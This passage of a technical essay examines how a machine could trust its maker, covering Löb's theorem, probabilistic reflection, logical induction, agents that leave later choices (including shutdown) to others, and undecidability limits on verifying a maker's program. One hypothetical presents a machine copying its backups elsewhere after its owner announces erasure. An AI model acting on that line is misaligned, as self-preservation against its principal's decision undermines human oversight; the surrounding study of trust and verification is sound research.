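That counterexample proves less than it seems to. In both worlds the agent considers only v possible, so it has the same beliefs in each and is never wrong about what it believes. Axioms D, 4 and 5 all hold for it, so the same example shows that KD45, in a language without self-reference, doesn't prove Löb's theorem either. Ahrenbach's proof that his systems are sound and complete also concerns that language, in which the logics he rejects are consistent too.

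Ahrenbach's systems become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added. The argument about Knows(x) in the section on naming the machine's source shows this for knowledge. It uses only the truth axiom and necessitation, which Ahrenbach keeps, and not positive introspection. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) credits the result to Richard Montague in 1963.

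The belief half fails too, without any help from T. Let k be a sentence equivalent to ¬Bk.

1. Bk → B¬Bk, because k and ¬Bk are provably equivalent.
2. Bk → ¬B¬Bk, by the consequence of Reasonable Belief derived above.
3. ¬Bk, from lines 1 and 2.
4. k, by the choice of k.
5. Bk, from line 4 by necessitation.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Ahrenbach removed positive introspection, but Reasonable Belief brings back a weak form of it that still causes the same trouble.

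A more thorough version of his idea does work. Gorbow proves the consistency of a system that allows self-reference and has closure and necessitation for knowledge. It replaces Kp → p with "if the agent knows p, then p is true", where "true" is a separate predicate with its own axioms. The system can infer p from a proof that p is true, but it does not have the conditional "if p is true, then p" for every sentence. Weaver's system omits the same conditional for assertibility.

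Gorbow's agent can prove that it never knows a contradiction, and by necessitation it knows this. So an agent can consistently believe in its own consistency if it has neither positive introspection nor Ahrenbach's substitute for it. But Gorbow points out that the system cannot also prove that the agent knows everything the system proves, because the system would then be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The agent therefore has to remain unsure how its knowledge relates to its own proofs.

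### Whether people can believe themselves consistent

In the 2025 blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether people face the same limit. Suppose a program could list all of someone's mathematical beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with PA. Let B* be everything that can be deduced from them in PA. B* is then an ordinary theory that includes PA, so by Gödel's second theorem it doesn't contain the statement that no contradiction follows from the person's beliefs. The person therefore doesn't believe that statement.

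For a theorem-prover this is nothing new. Schwarz's addition is that the beliefs need not be listable. Listability matters only for D3, which here means that if p follows from the person's beliefs, then "p follows from my beliefs" also follows from them. He sketches a proof that positive introspection would do instead:

1. Suppose p follows from the beliefs p1 to pn.
2. By positive introspection, the person also believes that they believe each of p1 to pn.
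3. PA can check the deduction of p from p1 to pn.
4. So "p follows from my beliefs" follows from the beliefs in line 2.

Even a mind that no program could imitate would then be unable to believe itself consistent, provided it was introspective, meaning that it knew what it believed, and also believed that it was introspective. The second condition is needed because Gödel's argument has to work within the mind's own beliefs. Schwarz suspects that weaker assumptions would suffice.

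He thinks the principles behind such paradoxes are part of what we mean by mathematical knowledge and belief, so these concepts are subtly inconsistent, like the concept of truth. He doesn't conclude that people should give up introspection. The inconsistency rarely matters in practice, but he thinks it undermines arguments such as Lucas's, which rely on our ability to reason coherently about our own mathematical beliefs.

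In April 2026 a commenter found a gap in Schwarz's argument. "My mathematical beliefs are consistent" is not a mathematical sentence, so someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could believe it without believing the long arithmetical formula that the argument rules out. The commenter added that a person with finitely many mathematical beliefs could describe them by listing their code numbers, but a sentence containing such a list will usually have a larger code number than any on the list, so it isn't one of the beliefs listed. Schwarz conceded the gap but still suspects a real paradox.

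A machine whose language contains only arithmetic can't use this gap, because the formula is its only way to state its consistency. If its language also had words for makers and machines, it might be able to use the gap by believing "the machine on this desk is consistent" without knowing that it is that machine.

### Keeping introspection instead

The logic G already combines closure, necessitation, positive introspection and self-reference, and it avoids inconsistency by leaving out D and T. Ahrenbach objects that a logic of belief without D merely describes the psychology of agents who sometimes contradict themselves. But a sound machine never contradicts itself, and G leaves out only the machine's assurance that it never does. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes a similar distinction to Gödel: a mathematician might see, perhaps on empirical grounds, that everything she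 knows is true, while denying that mathematics can prove it.

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a machine that has positive introspection, knows exactly which program produces its knowledge, and knows only truths, but doesn't know that it knows only truths. Timothy Carlson had earlier shown that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some program, as long as it doesn't know which. William Reinhardt proved that no such machine can know both its program and its truthfulness, a limit close to the one Benacerraf found.

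Alexander also reports results for groups of machines ranked in an order that has no endless descent. Each machine can know the exact program of every other, and can know that all those ranked below it are truthful. If the ranking does descend forever, no machines can know all this and also know some basic facts about computable ordinals. A machine ranked above its maker can know that the maker is truthful, however much more power the maker has over events.

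An agent would lose a good deal by giving up introspection. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, argues that an agent needs it to notice what it doesn't know, to improve its own routines, and to predict others who are trying to predict it. Giving up closure would be worse for a machine with a maker. The machine might believe that its maker is good, and that a good maker keeps the backups safe, yet not conclude that the backups are safe. By giving up introspection, the machine would gain only a belief in its own consistency, which implies nothing about its maker's reasoning or good will.

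A Löbian machine that understands its beliefs to be the output of its own program can't give up positive introspection, because its arithmetic proves it as a theorem even if the designer leaves it out of the axioms. If the machine is consistent, it also lacks general negative introspection. Proving ¬□p for even one sentence p would prove the machine's consistency, since an inconsistent machine proves everything, and a consistent Löbian machine can't prove its own consistency. So if it has found no proof that its maker is benevolent, it can't prove that no such proof exists.

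## The view that trust should be a matter of probability

In the logics of belief in the previous section, a machine either believes a sentence or doesn't. People trust each other by degrees, and a machine that assigned probabilities could do the same. It could judge how likely each of its maker's reports is to be true, without having to prove that they all are. Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, and that the Löbian obstacle therefore does not apply to agents that reason this way. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors.

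### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Suppose we read □p as "I assign p a probability of at least 90%". The counterpart of Löb's theorem would then be that a machine that proves "if I assign p a probability of at least 90%, then p" also proves p.

A contradiction ⊥ is a counterexample. Suppose the machine can prove that the probabilities it gives to a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that it gives the tautology ¬⊥ more than 90%. It then proves each of these:

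1. P(¬⊥) > 0.9.
2. P(⊥) < 0.1, because the two probabilities add up to 1.
3. P(⊥) ≥ 0.9 → ⊥, because line 2 makes the first half false.

If the counterpart held, the machine would now prove ⊥. Line 2 resembles a statement of the machine's own consistency, but the machine can prove it without becoming inconsistent.

For probabilistic reasoners, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at D3, the step from □p to □□p. A machine that gives p a probability of exactly 90% may be unsure whether the figure is slightly below 90%. It can be sure only of a slightly weaker claim, such as "I give p more than 89.9%". Suppose k is equivalent to "if I give k at least 95%, then p". The argument then yields only "if I give k at least 95.1%, then p", which is not enough to prove k. The proof fails for any margin above zero, however small. Payor's lemma doesn't use D3, so it may still help such reasoners cooperate.

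### What proofs about the world assume

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agents which act only on proofs never had the certainty they seem to lose because of the obstacle. A proof in pure arithmetic depends only on the axioms, but if an agent's goal concerns the world, its proofs also depend on its assumptions about the world, including the prior probabilities of various observations. They depend on its memory too, and any physical memory can become corrupted, so even a simple count of past observations assumes that the record is intact.

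If a machine proves from its logs that its backups are safe, but there is one chance in a thousand that someone has altered the logs, the proof alone cannot justify more than 99.9% confidence in the conclusion. Hibbard concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations, and they take far more work.

This is a good reason not to demand proof of a maker's conduct, but a machine can't use it to decide how far to trust a maker's mathematics. Hibbard's second argument addresses that question. The universe can hold only a finite amount of information, which he puts at no more than 10^124 bits over the next trillion years, so an agent needs only finite sets of numbers, programs and histories. In a theory about a finite set, "for every x" is short for a long list of cases, and a program can in principle settle any statement by checking each case. Such a theory also has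 code numbers for only finitely many proofs, so it cannot express its own consistency in the usual way, and Hibbard could find no counterpart of Gödel's theorems for it.

However, the list of cases may be far too long to check, as Hibbard acknowledges. If a machine cannot do the check itself and its maker reports the answer, knowing that the statement is decidable helps little, because the machine still has to decide whether to believe the maker.

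### Probabilities that refer to themselves

A machine that trusts by degrees needs to reason about its own probabilities, which could reintroduce the liar paradox. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to avoid it in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

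They require P to be coherent, meaning that it gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction 0, and that P(p) always equals P(p and q) plus P(p and not q). They add a reflection principle, for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(p) < b, then P("a < P(p) < b") = 1.

In words, if the probability of p lies strictly between two fractions, P is certain that it does.

Take a sentence g that is equivalent to "P(g) < 0.3".

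1. If P(g) were below 0.3, P would be certain of that, and so certain of g. Then P(g) would be 1.
2. If P(g) were above 0.3, P would be certain of that, and so certain that g is false. Then P(g) would be 0.
3. So P(g) is exactly 0.3.

There is no contradiction, because the principle applies only to intervals with 0.3 strictly inside them. P assigns probability 1 to P(g) lying between 0.299 and 0.301, or between any closer limits on either side of 0.3, but not to P(g) equalling 0.3. If the principle allowed "less than or equal to", we could set both a and b to 0.3. P would then assign probability 1 to P(g) being exactly 0.3, and therefore to g being false, so P(g) would be 0 instead of 0.3.

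The principle also changes the outcome for the careful engineer in the first section, who added □b → b to a machine that then proved b. The engineer could instead add "if I assign b a probability above 50%, then b", where b is the claim that the maker is benevolent. A machine that assigns b a probability of 20% is certain that its probability for b is below 50%, so the conditional is trivially true and the machine can stay at 20%. If its probability for b rose above 50%, the conditional would make it certain of b.

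P is still wrong about some of its own probabilities. Let h be a sentence equivalent to "P(h) < 1". If P(h) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to "P(h) < 1", and so to h, which is a contradiction. Hence P(h) is 1, and P assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P(h) is below 1. The error is smaller than any positive fraction, since P also assigns probability 1 to P(h) being above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on. But it means that P cannot be certain of its own reflection principle, even though it can follow it. If P were certain of the principle, it would reason from "P(h) < 1" that P("P(h) < 1") = 1, and so that P(h) = 1. Since it is already certain that P(h) < 1, it would be certain of a contradiction.

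No program can calculate P, even roughly. Suppose a program could give every P(p) to within 0.1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence d equivalent to "the program's figure for d is below 0.5". If the figure is below 0.5, PA proves this, because it proves the output of any program that halts, so d is a theorem and P(d) is 1. If the figure is 0.5 or more, PA refutes d in the same way, and P(d) is 0. Either way, the program's figure is wrong by at least 0.5. The proof that P exists uses a fixed-point theorem from topology to show that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle, but it does not construct one.

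### A market in mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory demands too much of a machine, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of q as of p whenever p implies q. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a program can carry out, which requires the machine's probabilities to improve over time but not to be coherent from the start.

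Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day, a theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the machine sets new prices. The machine is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (reasonably quickly) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

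To see how this makes the machine learn, suppose every sentence on an easily generated list is a theorem with a very long proof. If the machine kept pricing each day's new sentence at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and eventually collect a dollar for each, making an unlimited profit. The prices of new sentences on the list must therefore approach $1, perhaps long before anyone finds the proofs.

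*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction values a trader's shares in every possible "world", meaning every assignment of true and false that respects basic logic and the theorems found so far. A sentence that nobody can prove or refute can therefore keep an intermediate price. By contrast, a market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence would measure provability.

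The algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and limits their losses. On day n, it searches for prices at which their combined trades would gain at most 1/2^n dollars in any world, so their total gain never exceeds $1. It can find these prices by brute force because it needs only approximate prices for finitely many sentences each day. Trades must vary continuously with prices, which lets the algorithm handle versions of the liar paradox. For a series whose nth sentence is equivalent to "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents", the day-n price approaches 80 cents, and no fast strategy can tell whether it will be above or below that.

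This algorithm is much too slow to use. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, calls the algorithm computable but inefficient. The guarantees also cover only what happens eventually, over infinite lists of sentences, with no useful deadline. The probability assigned to any single sentence, such as b, can still be badly wrong on any given day.

### Trust in a later, better-informed self

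A logical inductor expects its later prices to be more accurate than its present ones. Suppose it prices a sentence at 20 cents today. It might assign a 20% chance to next month's price being 96 cents and an 80% chance to it being 1 cent, which averages 20 cents. If it expected a higher average, a trader could profit by buying now. So, apart from errors that shrink over time, today's price equals the expected later price.

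The stronger result is about what the inductor would believe if it learned its own later opinion. Roughly,

P_now(p, given that P_later(p) > 0.95) is at least about 0.95,

even if P_now(p) is only 0.2. By Löb's theorem, a Löbian machine has no comparable belief about proofs it has yet to find. MIRI presents this result as support for the intuition that reasoners can often be fairly confident in their future reasoning despite Gödel's theorems.

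The inductor's trust in its later self has an exception for paradoxical sentences. Let p be equivalent to "my later price for p will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learned that the later price would be 50 cents or more, it should conclude that p is false, however high that price is. The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. If the inductor learns only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives p a probability of roughly 50%.

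The later self is a stronger reasoner in one way, because it has received more proofs and run for longer. But it runs the same algorithm and gets its proofs from the same theorem-prover. A maker may use different methods and have different aims, and the theorem does not cover a maker's opinions.

### Belief that a stronger theory has no short contradiction

Garrabrant and colleagues do have a result about stronger theories. Let U be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Then on day n, the inductor's probability for

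"U has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols"

approaches 1 as n increases. An inductor whose theorem-prover uses PA can thus become confident that ZF has no contradiction within an enormous number of symbols. PA can eventually confirm each such statement by checking every proof up to the limit. The inductor becomes confident much sooner than that.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this would be unimpressive by itself, because a program could achieve it by treating every theory as consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But if a fast program lists a series of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is consistent approaches 0, even if the shortest contradictions are too long for anyone to have found.

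For any given n, the inductor can become almost certain that U has no contradiction of n or fewer symbols, yet remain uncertain that U is consistent. Consistency is the single sentence "for every n, U has no contradiction of n or fewer symbols". If U is ZF, and ZF is consistent, PA can neither prove nor refute this sentence, so the inductor's probability for it settles strictly between 0 and 1, and need not be high. The evidence never rules out a nonstandard number system in which one of the extra elements codes a contradiction.

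For many purposes, a machine needs only the limited statement. Suppose a maker who reasons in ZF proves that a program never deletes a backup. As with the limited trust described earlier, a deletion at step t would give a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and here we can also calculate a limit on the length of that proof. So if ZF has no proof of a contradiction within that limit, the program deletes no backup in its first t steps. The machine can rely on the maker's proof for a very long time, but not forever.

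### Agents that leave their later choices alone

Logical induction assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. *Understanding Trust* takes up that choice. Demski and colleagues say that one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different moments, or an AI system and a person. An AI that trusted people would be content to let them take their own actions, including switching it off.

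The results concern agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one version, the agent chooses a plan that specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on what the agent outwardly does and not on whether it modified itself to do it. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

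That proof is short because the agent makes all its choices at once and has no later decision to trust. In the second version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, which creates a coordination problem. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and is then told it is choosing a second time. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise.

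Their main theorem for this version can be illustrated with a machine that will choose a server for its backups tomorrow and could fix that choice tonight. The argument has four steps:

1. By fairness, fixing the choice is worth exactly as much as only pretending to fix it, if tomorrow's choice would turn out the same anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of tonight's and tomorrow's choices.
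3. The machine expects to do at least as well as that if it leaves tomorrow's choice to a calculation of the best combination.
4. It is certain that its ordinary decision rule will make the same choice as that calculation.

So the machine has no reason to settle on a server tonight. It only has to know the rule it will use to choose one, and doesn't have to predict the result.

Demski and colleagues present these results as sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. The results assume that each self-modification changes only one choice and doesn't lead to other self-modifications. Step 3 also assumes a great deal, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The argument requires an agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's framework could handle these, but no program can run that framework.

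Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction instead, but its early prices can be almost anything, and an updateless agent gives great weight to its earliest beliefs. A sentence that lists all of today's prices is also far too long to have a price today, so the agent cannot easily reason about what it will believe. A modification by Sam Eisenstat gives such long sentences sensible probabilities. They conjecture that this modification, with some further conditions, would support a better theorem, but they have not proved one.

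They have no theorem about trust in humans either. Their agent trusts its later choices because they maximise the same utility under the same beliefs. A maker with other aims also tries to make the best choice, but judges it by a different standard, so step 3 fails.

### Deferring to a maker with a record

A machine can still learn from a maker whose reasoning it can't certify. Suppose it assigns a probability of 20% to the claim p that a certain disk will fail this month. Its owner then reports that the disk will fail. The machine has a record of 200 earlier cases, in which the owner predicted failure for 95% of the disks that went on to fail and 10% of those that didn't.

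Of 1,000 disks like this one, about 200 will fail, and the owner will predict 190 of those failures. The other 800 will survive, and the owner will wrongly predict failure for 80 of them. So 190 of the 270 predictions of failure are correct, and the machine should raise its probability for p from 20% to about 70%.

The agent doesn't need a proof that the owner's reasoning is sound, but it must assume that this report resembles the earlier ones and that the record is genuine. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the owner forged the record and would predict failure whatever the truth. Then 950 of the 1,000 cases have a genuine record, and they yield about 180 correct predictions and 76 wrong ones. The other 50 yield 10 correct predictions and 40 wrong ones, so the probability of p rises only to about 62%.

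A logical inductor could learn to defer to its maker about mathematics in a similar way. If 70% of the claims the maker endorses are true, and no fast strategy can pick out the true ones, the inductor's prices for newly endorsed claims approach 70 cents. This requires a fast program that can list the endorsed claims and a theorem-prover that eventually proves or disproves them, so it works better for a maker that is a simple program than for a human maker.

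Now suppose the machine assigns the benevolence claim b a probability of 50%. An owner who cares about the backups and an owner who only wants to resell the good disks both want to know which disks will fail. If both would predict failures equally well, an accurate report is equally likely from either, so the probability of b stays at 50% even after two hundred of them.

The owner might say, "I mean you well." Suppose a kind owner would say this 99 times out of 100, and an indifferent owner who wants the machine's cooperation would say it 90 times. Hearing the statement then raises the probability of b from 50% to about 52%. The record with disks doesn't make the statement more convincing, because the machine has never been able to check what the owner says about motives.

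A record of accuracy can even count against b. Suppose the owner has been as reliable about future plans as about disks, and announces that the backups will be erased on Friday. If the machine thought erasure was 20% likely before the announcement, it should now think it about 70% likely. A better record would give the machine even less reason to expect its backups to survive.

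## Where the views disagree: good will, conduct and real agents

The views above disagree about how much reliability has to do with good will. An owner who promises to erase the machine's backups, and then does, is reliable but has no good will toward it. The views also disagree about whether a machine could prove good will at all, and about whether real reasoners are enough like theorem-provers for Löb's theorem to apply to them.

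### Truthful makers and kind makers

Call a maker truthful if everything it proves or reports is true, and kind if the benevolence claim b is true of it. All four combinations are possible:

| | Kind | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Reports that a disk is failing and replaces it | Reports that it will erase the backups and erases them |
| Untruthful | Says that a sound disk is failing, so that the machine will agree to move to a better one | Says that a failing disk is sound and lets it fail |

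A machine with blanket trust in a truthful maker never picks up a false belief from it. This trust is useful even if the maker is hostile, because a machine that believes Monday's announcement has four days to copy its backups elsewhere. A kind but untruthful maker can give the machine many false beliefs, and perhaps make it inconsistent, without harming the backups. The maker who lies about the failing disk can do its damage only if the machine trusts it.

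Kind people can be unreliable in ordinary ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* describes an employer who cares about the women who work for him but, because of stereotypes about their intelligence, doesn't give them hard tasks they would welcome. They may recognise that he means well and still not trust him.

Descartes thought that God could not be both good and deceptive. But he explained why a good God allows human error partly by saying that we don't know God's purposes. In *Descartes's sceptical theism*, Robinson (2012) examines the objection that God might then have a good reason, unknown to us, for making even our clearest perceptions unreliable. He argues that Descartes can avoid this objection. Human makers can easily be both good and deceptive. For example, a programmer might give a delivery robot a map on which the Earth is flat, because the calculations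 are faster and the error over a few streets is too small to matter.

However, b does require some reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts competence as well as willingness among the conditions of trustworthiness. A well-meaning owner who miscalculates when a disk will fail may lose the backups, and b is then false. But an error matters here only if the maker acts on it.

Löb's theorem therefore affects b in some cases and not in others. Suppose a PA machine's maker is a program that searches for proofs in ZF and, whatever it finds, copies the backups to a fresh disk every night. The machine can prove from the code that the copying never stops. If the stated good requires only that, the machine has proved b, although it can't prove that its maker's mathematics is even consistent. Now suppose a ZF machine's maker proves theorems in PA and wipes the disks at midnight. The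 machine can prove the whole soundness schema for its maker and also refute b.

Suppose the first maker instead moves the backups whenever ZF proves that the move is safe. To prove b from this description, the PA machine has to infer "this move is safe" from "ZF proves that this move is safe", and the Löbian obstacle blocks that inference. The theorem is an obstacle to proving b when the argument relies on the maker's reasoning, but a machine that can show in another way that the maker's acts are harmless doesn't need the inference.

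A designer can also make Löb's theorem apply through the definition of benevolence. Suppose a maker counts as benevolent only if it is truthful, so the machine has the axiom b → (□_U p → p) for every p. If the machine is consistent and can verify that U extends its own theory, it can't prove b. The same holds if the definition requires only that a benevolent maker be consistent. The designer can still add b as an axiom, unless b implies that the machine's theory would remain consistent with b included, in which case adding b makes the theory inconsistent.

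Philosophers also dispute whether a trustworthy person needs a particular motive, such as caring about whoever trusts them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. On her account, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. A machine that accepts only proofs it has checked would then not trust its maker at all. Blanket trust does expose a machine to its maker's errors, but the formula □_U p → p contains nothing about motives. If benevolence requires a caring motive, a designer has to describe that motive in the machine's language, and a proof that the maker is sound won't show that the maker has it.

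So the dispute about reliability is largely about what b means. Once a designer defines b and specifies which of its own conclusions the maker acts on, we can work out whether Löb's theorem applies.

### Benevolence as a claim about conduct

A designer can leave motives out by defining b as a claim about what the maker's program does, such as "this program never erases the backups". One erasure would refute this claim, but no amount of good behaviour can prove it, because the program may erase the backups on the next step.

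*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. The program must never perform a forbidden action, such as erasing the backups. Suppose some method could tell, for every program, whether it ever erases them.

1. Take any program M and any input for it.
2. Write a new program that runs M on that input, without letting M touch the disks, and erases the backups if M stops.
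3. The new program erases the backups exactly if M stops.
4. So the method's answer about the new program also settles whether M stops.

Alan Turing proved that no method can settle this for every M, so the supposed method doesn't exist. Nor is there a method that eventually confirms every harmless program and never confirms a harmful one. If there were, one could apply it to a program while also watching that program run, which eventually exposes any erasure. One of the two tests would always give an answer, so together they would be the method just ruled out.

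Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to all behaviour. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. For example, anyone can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states by counting them.

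Pérez-Acle also constructs a harmless program that a given checker fails to recognize as harmless. In the version for a machine and its maker, the maker's program searches for a proof, in the machine's theory, that the program itself never erases the backups. If it finds one, it erases them. If the machine is consistent, no such proof exists, because the program would find it and erase the backups, and the machine could then verify the erasure and contradict itself. So the search goes on forever and the backups are safe, but the machine can't prove that they are. Here b is equivalent to its own unprovability in the machine's theory, which makes it a Gödel sentence. A maker who can prove the machine consistent can prove b, and so can know itself to be harmless when its machine cannot.

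Few makers would write such a program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such trouble is not typical and comes from programs built to cause it. But even a short program that isn't perverse can be hard to judge. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any practical test run.

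### Makers whose conduct a machine can prove

Rice's theorem rules out a method for all programs, which leaves plenty of individual programs that a machine can judge. Suppose the maker's program starts with two copies of the backups. Each night it writes a new copy, and then it erases the oldest if there are more than two. A PA machine can prove that there are always at least two copies:

1. At the start there are two.
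2. Writing a copy raises the number by one.
3. The program erases a copy only if there are more than two, so at least two remain.
4. By induction, the number never falls below two.

This proof covers every future night, which no amount of watching could do, but it does not cover fires or worn-out disks, which are not part of the program.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that designers should build AI systems from parts with proved properties rather than try to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. In one of their designs, a judge program checks each output of a model that always halts, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default answer. Every final output then satisfies the judge, whatever the model produces. They concede that writing a good judge is the main difficulty.

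Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check of this kind covers only one fixed system. If the system rewrites itself, the certificate applies to a program that no longer exists, and no algorithm can tell in general whether the system will still be safe after the next rewrite. This seems to me a fair limit on what Melo and colleagues show, though a designer can avoid it by forbidding rewrites. A machine usually can't forbid its maker to change, so its proof about the copying program applies to the maker only as long as the maker keeps running that program.

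Limiting the claim to a fixed period makes it decidable but can leave it impractical to check. Anyone can find out whether a program erases the backups within a year by running it for a year in isolation. But a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle shows that, as a result, a checker that is right about every program must spend roughly the whole time limit on some of them. A slow machine with a fast maker could therefore need far longer than a year to check what its maker will do within a year. Limiting memory leads to a similar problem. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states and must eventually repeat itself, but 300 bits, about enough to store 37 letters, already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

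Defining b by harm avoided also leaves out help. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that every request must eventually receive an answer. No method can confirm all the programs that keep this rule, and none can confirm all those that break it. A machine that has waited a month for its maker to restore a file can't tell whether the maker has abandoned it or is slow. A deadline partly solves this problem, because one failure is again enough to refute the claim that every request gets an answer within a day. A machine with a clock can then at least catch a maker who misses the deadline.

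### Judging a maker without its program

All this assumes that the machine can read the maker's program. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction in that case "computational, not informational", because the machine has all the facts but no method for drawing the conclusion from them. Without the program, it lacks the facts too. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 nights without harm. One program could produce that record and continue the same way forever, while another could produce the same record and erase everything the next night. The machine cannot distinguish the two by deduction from the record alone.

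Probability helps here, but how much depends on the machine's initial assumptions. Suppose it treats each night as an independent trial with an unknown chance of harm, and starts with every value of that chance equally likely. After 1,000 harmless nights, it puts the chance of harm on the next night at 1 in 1,002. But it assigns a probability of only about 50% to another 1,000 harmless nights, and zero to all future nights being harmless. If it instead starts with a 50% probability that the maker never does harm, and spreads the other 50% as before, the same record raises the probability that the maker never does harm to 99.9%.

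Both calculations leave out a maker who planned from the start to do harm on night 1,001. For 1,000 nights, that maker behaves just like a harmless one, so the record doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a monitor can miss harm that its vocabulary can't describe. A machine that records how many backups exist, but not what is in them, would count a night of silent corruption as a good one.

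People often judge each other without source code, but they get their starting probabilities from knowing a good deal about what people are like. A machine would need similar knowledge, either from its designer or from experience with many makers.

### Which reasoners the theorem covers

Löb's theorem applies to a reasoner if a program can list the reasoner's beliefs, those beliefs include enough arithmetic, and the reasoner believes everything that follows from them. The result is interesting only if the reasoner is also consistent. PA and ZF meet these conditions, but it is less clear whether other reasoners do.

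A prover that stops after a million steps breaks the second condition, because it may prove p and p → q but run out of steps before it proves q. Such a limit doesn't reliably exempt a prover from Löb's theorem, though, because a bounded version of the theorem covers many provers with one, provided their proofs can describe other proofs efficiently. Critch's version assumed that the system can verify any proof with a second proof at most a constant multiple of its length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a polynomial bound, such as the square of the length, is enough.

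People fail the second condition much more thoroughly, and they hold beliefs that contradict each other. It is also unclear whether any program could list what a person believes. So Löb's theorem doesn't imply that someone who says "I am consistent" is inconsistent, but that doesn't make the statement true. The theorem may well still apply to what a person would be entitled to believe after drawing every conclusion and removing every contradiction.

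*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) compares people with machines more directly. It argues that if an AI system is accurate, and people trust it to be accurate, then people can solve some problems that the system cannot. It doesn't claim that human reasoning is better overall, and it acknowledges that people have limited resources and make mistakes. Like Benacerraf's reply to Lucas, it suggests asking what the human is assuming. Someone entitled to assume that a system is accurate has a premise that the system may be unable to use about itself.

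Some writers apply the incompleteness theorems directly to language models. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false and inconsistent output, lists Gödel's second theorem among the reasons language models contradict themselves, arguing that a model can't prove its own generation process consistent. This doesn't follow, since PA is consistent but can't prove that it is. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) is more careful and states the conditions explicitly, but it assumes that the reasoning of generative models satisfies them.

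A language model probably meets two of the conditions. A program could list the model's assertions by running it on every possible prompt, and the model can state the axioms of arithmetic and reason from them. But it falls short of deductive closure, which requires a reasoner to draw every consequence of what it asserts, however remote. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models can apply the rules of a statute. Frontier models made no errors on 43 straightforward eligibility questions. When the rules contained exceptions to exceptions, there were systematic failures across eight models from two providers, although some models passed some of the tests. Newer models may well pass them all, but that would not show that they draw every consequence.

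Suppose we add to a model's assertions every sentence that can be deduced from them. If the model has ever asserted a sentence in reply to one prompt and its negation in reply to another, the resulting set contains every sentence, and Löb's theorem holds for it trivially. To get an interesting theory, we would first have to decide which assertions count as the model's beliefs.

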